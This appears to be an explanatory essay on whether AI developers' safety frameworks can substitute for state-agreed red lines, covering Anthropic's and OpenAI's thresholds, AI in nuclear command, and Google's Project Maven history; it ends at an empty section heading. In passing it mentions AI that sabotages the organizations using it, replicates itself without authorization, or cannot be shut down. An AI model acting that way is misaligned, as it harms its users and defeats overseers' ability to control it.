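# Company AI risk thresholds and state military and intelligence programs

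## Company thresholds, usage policies and red lines for states

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are rules they set for themselves. In its framework, a developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability it considers too dangerous without stronger safeguards, and promises to add those safeguards or halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind also has one.

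Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI, and they buy some of it from these same companies. Scientists and campaigners have proposed a different kind of limit for governments, called red lines. These would be prohibitions, agreed between states, on particular AI uses or behaviors. Several concern acts that only a government can commit, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

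The substitution claim is the view that AI developers' own thresholds make red lines between states unnecessary. It is appealing because company thresholds already exist, while most of the proposed red lines have not been adopted. Whether it holds depends on what the companies have promised and whether those promises cover states' military or intelligence work at all.

### One threshold from trigger to response

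Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It contains four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one for AI that automates research. The research threshold is the most useful to follow, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met it.

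Anthropic counts this threshold as met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, which Anthropic calls dramatic acceleration, the company sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the normal pace, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend looks likely to reinforce itself. The pace must be twice both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

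Under the policy, the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings the gains of two normal years. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined annual gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a single year with an 81-fold gain counts as double the pace. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, since twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

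Anthropic has no set list of tests with pass marks for its thresholds, and writes that it cannot yet say in detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. Instead, the company's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, with the evidence on each threat and their view on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure, receive the report afterwards. They must approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

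Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the Trust's approval. They must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements, but they cannot block its decisions.

Anthropic showed how much judgment all this involves when, on November 10, 2026, it amended the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A safety document dated one day earlier had put its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction,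 since one document is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. That seems right, but it means that Anthropic can meet the threshold on the basis of a forecast made by the people building the models.

The promised response comes in two parts, and the gap between them matters. Anthropic lists its own plans next to each threshold. For automated research they include:

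- ambitious security projects to hold off the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of internal AI development, which AI systems then search for trouble
- systematic checks on Claude's behavior
- red-teaming (attacks on one's own safeguards to find weaknesses) that outperforms outside bounty hunters

Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It still finished the red-teaming goal on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

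Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding than its own plans. Under these recommendations, a developer should be able to argue strongly that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model. The same should hold for malicious insiders, and Anthropic wants controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

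GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with a conditional one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, it will delay its work until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

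The policy binds only Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its public log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that some changes loosened the policy and others tightened it. In May 2025 the company narrowed a security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers.

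Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes governments mostly as attackers who might steal or misuse a model. A government customer's use of a model triggers none of the policy's thresholds. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and Anthropic notes that the sabotage threshold may one day apply to AI deployed inside governments.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on a commitment in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework calls for halting further development at its highest risk level, Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out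 new kinds of attack from a broad instruction. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, met this definition, and it paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of tighter security rules. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold on its largest planned run. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

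These documents have some effect, since a threshold can slow a company down and cost it money. But OpenAI ran the tests, made the determination and defined which safeguards were enough. In its August post, it also announced that it would revise the framework.

### Usage policies

A usage policy is the part of a contract that lists what customers may not do with a model. Customers agree to these limits, which apply largely regardless of how capable the model is. A safety framework instead contains the developer's promises about its own conduct, which take effect as its models become more capable.

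Anthropic keeps its risk thresholds separate from its Usage Policy and leaves harms short of catastrophe largely to the policy. The one connection is that, for its weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers quickly detect and act on usage policy violations. Developers can do that only if they can see what customers are doing, which they cannot do in classified deployments, where models run on secret government networks.

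Governments can also negotiate contract terms, and they have more leverage than most buyers. A government can ask for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law permits. The best-known dispute between a developer and the Pentagon (the US defense department, which now uses the name Department of War) was about terms of this kind. According to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract. These restrictions belong to a usage policy and apply regardless of what a model can do, so the dispute did not involve capability thresholds.

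### The Seoul commitments

Safety frameworks spread beyond a few companies at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted and where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

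According to the law firm Freshfields, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would deem a risk intolerable unless mitigated, and explaining how it planned to stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk under the threshold, and to release details of its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

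Governments convened the Seoul summit and announced the commitments, but each company decides for itself what risk is intolerable, and nobody checks one company's answer against another's. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, classes the text as a private-sector proposal that no one has enacted. The commitment not to build above the threshold is also in tension with Anthropic's later statement that it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. The two are compatible only because Anthropic may set its "intolerable" threshold higher than the one in those recommendations.

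The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations at the same summit also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. They did so in a ministerial statement separate from the companies' pledges.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Sixteen months later, a civil society campaign asked states to go further. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on September 22, 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley ran the campaign. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organizations had signed at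 the launch. The list has grown since, and includes former heads of state as well as people who work at AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers proposed that states endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and that a UN dialogue in Geneva refine them in July. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. The treaty would have an independent verification body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

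The Call does not endorse any particular red line. Its organizers give ten examples, divided into AI uses (how people may use a system) and AI behaviors (what a system may do). The table below instead sorts the examples by who would have to obey, which is more helpful for the substitution claim. This sorting involves some judgment, because the organizers rarely say who that is. The last column gives the nearest threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI. It draws in part on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

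| Example prohibition | Addressed to | Reason | Nearest company threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating nuclear launch or critical command decisions to AI | States | Only governments hold this authority | None |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | States | Armed forces deploy and use them | None |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | States, mainly | The precedent is a text that UNESCO's member states adopted | None |
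| AI that deceives users into thinking it is human | Developers | Companies run the products that users meet | None |
| Child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Developers, mainly | The entry requires child-rights assessments before release | None |
| Superhuman persuasion that manipulates large populations | Both | Companies deploy the systems; states can run influence campaigns | OpenAI: harmful manipulation |
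| Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Both | Developers control release; states also mount such attacks | OpenAI: Critical cyber level |
| AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction | Both | Developers deploy the systems; the weapons conventions bind states | Both companies |
| AI that replicates or significantly improves itself without human authorization | Developers | The ban falls on building and deploying | Partial: Anthropic's automated research |
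| AI that people cannot shut down after losing control of it | Developers | The ban falls on building | Partial: OpenAI's loss of control |

Neither company has a threshold that matches the three entries for states, and the next revision could not simply add one, because a capability threshold measures what a model can do. A government that hands a launch decision to a computer has made a bad choice about authority, and it could make that choice with a crude program that crosses no threshold. An army can likewise field an autonomous weapon with quite modest software. The entries addressed to both states and companies are less clear-cut, since a developer's safeguards may keep a dangerous ability away from most people and still leave a state free to build it in its own laboratories.

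### Three versions of the substitution claim

People who say that company thresholds can replace red lines may mean very different things. The strongest claim is that thresholds replace all red lines. A weaker claim is that they replace only the red lines for developers, and those for states remain necessary. Another is that thresholds serve until states agree on something better.

None of the companies and campaigners whose texts bear on the question clearly advocates the full version of the claim, that states need no agreements on their own use of AI. The closest example is a policy that would fit with the claim if it were true. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on what the White House calls super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary text about internal controls, audits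 and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord is a form of self-regulation, but signing it is far from arguing that states need no agreements on their own use of AI. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

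None of these texts explicitly argues that developers alone should set red lines, but several arrangements imply it. The Seoul commitments leave each company to define intolerable risk, and GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This approach has some merit because developers work directly with the models and can rewrite a threshold in weeks, while a treaty that fixed its definitions in 2024 would already be out of date. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists from several countries, takes a related position. It puts the burden on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a red line, which is different from letting them decide where the line is.

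The best evidence against letting company thresholds replace common rules, even just for developers, comes from a developer. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant companies, decided which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judged whether the arguments were good enough. It adds that countries should harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic is not offering its thresholds as a replacement for common rules, since it says it cannot keep to the safe course alone.

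Anthropic's chief executive is the clearest advocate of voluntary company measures as an interim step. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as first steps toward legislation and asks the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety. The idea of voluntary measures as an interim step is older than the companies' frameworks. When eight more companies made voluntary safety pledges to the Biden White House in September 2023, the administration called the pledges an "important bridge to government action", in a fact sheet that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. Some supporters worry about how long voluntary measures will have to stand in for government action. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, one participant quotes an earlier warning that voluntary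 commitments, and even regulation, could prove too hard to enforce across the board.

The legislation in Amodei's essay would rest on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. All five concern how companies build and release models, so the first three rows of the table would stay the same even if Congress passed the whole program and China matched it.

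The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is closest to the interim version but makes a stronger demand, that red lines "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". Its organizers credit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with starting to implement red lines on AI behaviors, and say that the companies' definitions need harmonizing and strengthening. They make no such claim about red lines on uses, such as nuclear command, autonomous weapons and surveillance. They suggest that states turn the Seoul pledges into shared thresholds and then write those into national regulation and public procurement, which would put them into governments' own contracts for AI.

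## Human control of nuclear launch

The Global Call's examples of red lines include a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions. This is the proposed red line that applies most clearly to governments, because nine states have nuclear weapons and no company can launch one. Several of those states have already promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but their promises differ in wording and legal force.

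Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the military term for the systems behind a nuclear launch. In an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani (2026) describe NC3 as the linked systems for situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and carrying out commands. They use "AI" to mean systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to systems that follow pre-programmed rules. This distinction is useful, but a system that follows fixed rules can also remove people from a launch decision.

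### From early warning to launch

The chain begins with early warning. Satellites and radars watch for missiles, and computers turn their signals into alerts. A trained model could sort real launches from noise faster than an operator can. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have little real data to train on or test against. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system may do well in simulations and then raise a false alarm in a real crisis. An adversary might also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat.

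Human control of nuclear launch takes more than a person at a screen. *The Dead Hand* (2009), journalist David Hoffman's history of the end of the Cold War arms race, describes how Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly called it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He could overrule the system because he had a few minutes to think and a reason to doubt it that didn't come from the system itself.

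The next stage is decision support, in which software combines reports from many sources into a picture for commanders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, quotes the head of US nuclear forces telling Congress in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. The command already uses them to analyze large streams of data. Kimball worries about automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, has warned that a neatly combined picture may give leaders false confidence in what they know. To stay in control at this stage, a leader would need to see where a conclusion came from and how uncertain it is.

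AI could play a large role in nuclear targeting without controlling the launch. Planners choose targets long in advance, and software could help them do it. During a war, it could also generate new strike options and present them to the president, a practice that Kimball calls adaptive targeting. The president would still choose, but only among those options. Meaningful human control requires that people be able to decide which options are included and have enough time to reject them all.

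The last step is launch authority, which covers the decision to launch and the order that carries it to the crews. Most people picture a machine taking over this step when they hear of AI and nuclear weapons, and it is also the step that states find easiest to rule out automating. The requirement is that a person with the legal authority makes the decision, and that no software can send a valid order without it.

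A state could meet the requirement at the last step and still lose much of the control that matters. A president might approve an option that software selected in response to an alert that software raised, with very little time to question either. AI outside NC3 can add to the pressure. Kimball notes that if one state's AI could continuously track another's missiles and submarines, the other might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate.

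Faster analysis by AI could also leave leaders more of their few minutes to decide, and better sorting of signals could prevent false alarms like the one Petrov faced. In October 2024 the previous head of US nuclear forces argued that advanced AI gives commanders "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. These benefits are plausible, but they come from the early steps of the chain. No one whose position appears in these sources argues for letting a machine give the launch order.

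### Perimeter

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer to automating nuclear launch than any other state, using its own engineers and 1980s technology. Soviet planners feared that American missiles could kill the leadership in Moscow before anyone ordered a response. According to Hoffman, they considered and rejected a fully automatic system, in which a computer alone would order retaliation. They instead built a partly automatic one called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985.

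Perimeter was normally off. In a crisis, the high command could switch it on, in effect giving advance permission to launch. The system then checked whether its links to the leadership had gone dead and whether sensors had picked up signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both were true, the authority to launch passed to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

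Perimeter kept people in the loop, but they were fairly junior officers, cut off from everyone above them, and what they knew about the war outside came from Perimeter's own instruments. This would probably meet a definition of human control that requires some human to make the launch decision, but not one that requires the head of state to make it.

Perimeter also complicates the argument that leaders will never hand over launch authority because they want to keep it. Soviet leaders wanted to keep it, but they built a way to pass it on because they feared losing it in the first minutes of a war. Any state with that fear has the same motive today. The Soviets built Perimeter without an AI company or anything that would now be called a dangerous model.

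### What states have promised

Most of the pledges since 2022 are short, and how much of the chain they cover depends on their exact wording. Kimball collects several of them, and the table lists these alongside the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Who and when | Wording | Legal status | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
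| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper; a political statement | All of it, where the action is critical |
| US Congress, 2024 | AI must not compromise "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Policy set out in a US statute | Carrying out the order |
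| Biden and Xi, November 16, 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching readouts from the two governments; no treaty | The launch decision |
| UN General Assembly, December 1, 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications | Resolution; not legally binding | All of it |
| United States, 2026 | a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | National report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | All of it |
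| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | National report to the same conference | Not specified |

In the 2022 paper, the three governments promised human involvement in "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Informing a decision means supplying the warning and the options, so the promise applies well before the final order. Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation was narrower, because a state could let AI run its early warning and draw up its target lists and still keep to the wording, as long as a person made the final choice.

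None of these texts is a treaty. Only the US statute has the force of law, and it binds only the United States, where Congress can change it. Such language is also easy to drop. A draft of the State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word, but the version now in force leaves it out.

The General Assembly came closest to a general rule with a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Any state that did so would tell other governments about its measures voluntarily and only as far as national security allowed.

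The UN General Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its vote record. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The opposition looks odd, since three of the states that voted no had written the 2022 pledge, and the resolution's preamble quotes the French and British version of it.

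Mennesson and Harjani report the reasons these governments gave. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan found the text too narrow because it left out risks that arise outside nuclear command systems. None of these objections is to human control itself. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to keep even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. They are probably right, and Russia's objection supports their view. According to Kimball, the nuclear powers have never held sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice, so Russia's condition remains unmet.

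According to the United Nations, the General Assembly passed a companion resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it too, but Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. British and French opposition therefore seems to be specific to nuclear weapons, while US opposition is broader. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation objecting to the general resolution as a step toward "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

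### Trump and Xi, September and November 2026

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, discussed AI at summits in September and November 2026, and each government published its own version of the talks. Shortly before the Washington summit on September 24, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) urged the two presidents to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Their agreement was more modest. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, to exchange "views on risks and benefits". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

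China's version put more weight on control. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two sides should jointly prevent its misuse. The general principle of human control would cover nuclear launch, but the ministry did not connect it with nuclear weapons.

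The accounts diverged further after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

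*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the talks, does not describe an agreement either, and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, treats Bessent's account as the agreement but adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

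After the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May, Trump spoke of "a very good understanding" on denuclearization but added that nobody had committed to anything. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

Bessent may still be right, since official readouts leave things out and Beijing may have chosen not to publish what Xi said in private. But the November understanding is a weaker pledge than the one from 2024, when both governments published the same commitment. Bessent's wording is also looser. A nuclear strike would count as a major military operation, but a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves whatever the screen recommends.

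### What the companies' rules contain

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a capability threshold for nuclear command. OpenAI's framework mentions nuclear weapons, but it covers the risk that a model might help someone build one, not who may launch the weapons that states already have.

Among company thresholds, Anthropic's sabotage threshold, which may one day apply to AI inside governments, comes closest to covering human control of nuclear launch. An untrustworthy model in a missile warning center would be a clear example of the danger it addresses. But the threshold concerns the model's reliability, so a perfectly reliable model with launch authority would not cross it.

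Usage policies could in principle reach further, but neither of the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract mentions nuclear command. The ban on fully autonomous weapons would presumably cover a system that launched missiles by itself, but not a model that sorts warning signals or proposes targets for an officer to approve, and states are more likely to want AI for those steps.

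People at the companies take an interest in the problem. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended a conference on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, in July 2026, and that an OpenAI employee spoke on its panel about nuclear weapon systems. Kimball, also on the panel, argued that the leaders of AI companies have a moral responsibility to help but "cannot be counted on" to solve the problem.

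Even if a company went much further, barring every customer from using its models anywhere in nuclear command and detecting and stopping every violation, the rule would cover only that company's models. A nuclear-armed state has its own weapons laboratories, engineers and secret sensor data, and it could train a narrow model to recognize missile launches without help from any AI company. It would not even need a trained model for the launch step, as Perimeter showed.

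Such a rule would still be worth having. General-purpose language models are most useful in decision support, where a state would also find them hardest to replace with its own. In his speech, Kimball quotes the view of many experts that today's models are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for mission-critical work such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. A supplier that kept its models out of that work could reduce a real risk, at least until the government found another supplier, but it could not decide for the government who gives the order to launch.

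### Checking the pledges

The most common objection to the states' pledges is that nobody can check them, partly because their terms are poorly defined. Kimball writes that "human in the loop" has no agreed meaning and no accountability mechanism behind it, and Mennesson and Harjani ask what would qualify as oversight in systems that states deliberately keep opaque. A government can therefore claim to have kept its pledge under almost any arrangement that includes a person.

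A second difficulty is that satellites cannot see the software inside a command bunker. They can count missile silos, so Kimball thinks a freeze on strategic launchers would be fairly easy to verify from a distance, but two identical bunkers could run on very different rules. Governments also have good reasons for secrecy, since an inspector who learned how a launch system works would learn how to attack it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the public heard of it only in the 1990s.

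The main reply is to replace the vague principle with specific engineering limits. Kimball calls these firebreaks, automatic barriers that stop a command system from taking any step toward nuclear use without human approval. He proposes keeping early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, so that a software error alone could not cause a launch. He would also bar AI-assisted software from choosing targets, whether in peacetime plans or during a nuclear war.

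Firebreaks help with the problem of definition because engineers can determine whether a cable connects two systems, but they can hardly determine whether a president exercised meaningful judgment. Secrecy remains a problem, because someone would still have to enter the bunker and look. But a firebreak protects a state from its own software even if no rival believes the firebreak exists, so governments have a reason to build firebreaks without waiting for a way to inspect each other's.

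The argument is weaker for targeting and decision support. A state that keeps AI out of those steps may lose speed, and it will wonder whether its rivals have also kept AI out. For these steps, Kimball suggests that military officials report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, that an expert body of governments discuss the reports, and that independent auditors check whether states follow best practice. Reports would at least give other governments specific claims to question. Independent audits seem much less likely while the nuclear powers will not vote for a resolution that asks them to share information voluntarily.

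The Castel Gandolfo conference ended with a call for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Negotiators would have to settle whether "reckless" covers only the launch order or also the warnings and target lists behind it. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, thinks the declaration's value depends on whether governments turn it into rules and developers make the relevant systems transparent. For now, the prospects for a treaty are poor. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the limits of the 2025 resolution to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. In 2026 the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement for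 the third time in a row.

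## Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, after staff protests over a Pentagon drone project, Google adopted a public rule against building AI for weapons. The rule named kinds of work that Google itself would not do, regardless of the customer or the model's capability, so it was neither a capability threshold nor a usage policy. Google dropped the rule in February 2025. Less than fifteen months later, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks.

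### Project Maven

The US deputy secretary of defense founded Project Maven on April 26, 2017, to turn the Pentagon's huge volume of data into usable intelligence more quickly. Under the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the project would start with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Software would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert an analyst.

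In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed Google's part in Project Maven. They reported that drones collected more video than analysts could watch, and that the Pentagon wanted software that could recognize up to 38 categories of object. Maven could also track individuals as they came and went from different places.

Accounts differ on what Google supplied. The company told Conger and Cameron that it provided open-source programming tools for recognizing objects in unclassified data, that the software flagged images for people to review, and that the work was "for non-offensive uses only". The digital rights group EFF noted that Google employees had implied in a protest letter that the company also lent its machine-learning expertise and engineers. The "non-offensive" label is doubtful because The Intercept (2018) described the project's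 aim as helping analysts target bombing strikes better, and a person who reviews a flagged image may be choosing what to bomb.

Google had quietly won the contract in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that executives played down the deal to uneasy staff as worth $9 million, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

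In a letter that Global News reprinted, employees told chief executive Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project. Several thousand people signed it, and nearly a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics also called on Google to end the contract. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to The Intercept, Google did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts.

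### The four clauses of 2018

Google published its AI Principles the same month. After seven general objectives, Google listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
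- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google called the principles "concrete standards" and said it would keep working with armed forces in other fields, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

It is hard to say whether the weapons clause would have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in video is analysis. But the clause also covered a technology's "implementation", and software that helps analysts pick bombing targets arguably facilitates injury quite directly. The principles gave no outsider a say in how to read them, so only Google could settle such questions. A later edition of the 2018 text of Google's *AI Principles* left out the paragraph on military work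 and closed with a warning that "this list may evolve".

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Tech Inquiry, a group that tracks government contracts, cites an inspector general's finding that Maven issued four contracts between September 2018 and February 2020. Three went to ECS Federal, the company through which Google had worked. Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft and Amazon also took on related work, identifying objects in aerial footage, Microsoft from 2019 for $30 million and Amazon from 2020 for $20 million. AI News reported in December 2019 that the data analysis company Palantir had stepped in to develop Maven. Palantir's role later grew, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending ceiling for its Maven Smart System to $1.3 billion through 2029. US forces used the system in the Iran war of 2026.

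Google's exit was incomplete at first. In an early 2019 email, Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, repeated that the company would not renew the contract but, according to The Intercept (2019), appeared to hedge on fully cutting ties with the project.

Google's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using AI on drone footage. It may have delayed the program or reduced its quality, but Microsoft was doing similar work within about a year. The employees had also made a narrower request, that their own company stay out of war, and they got that for several years.

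### February 4, 2025

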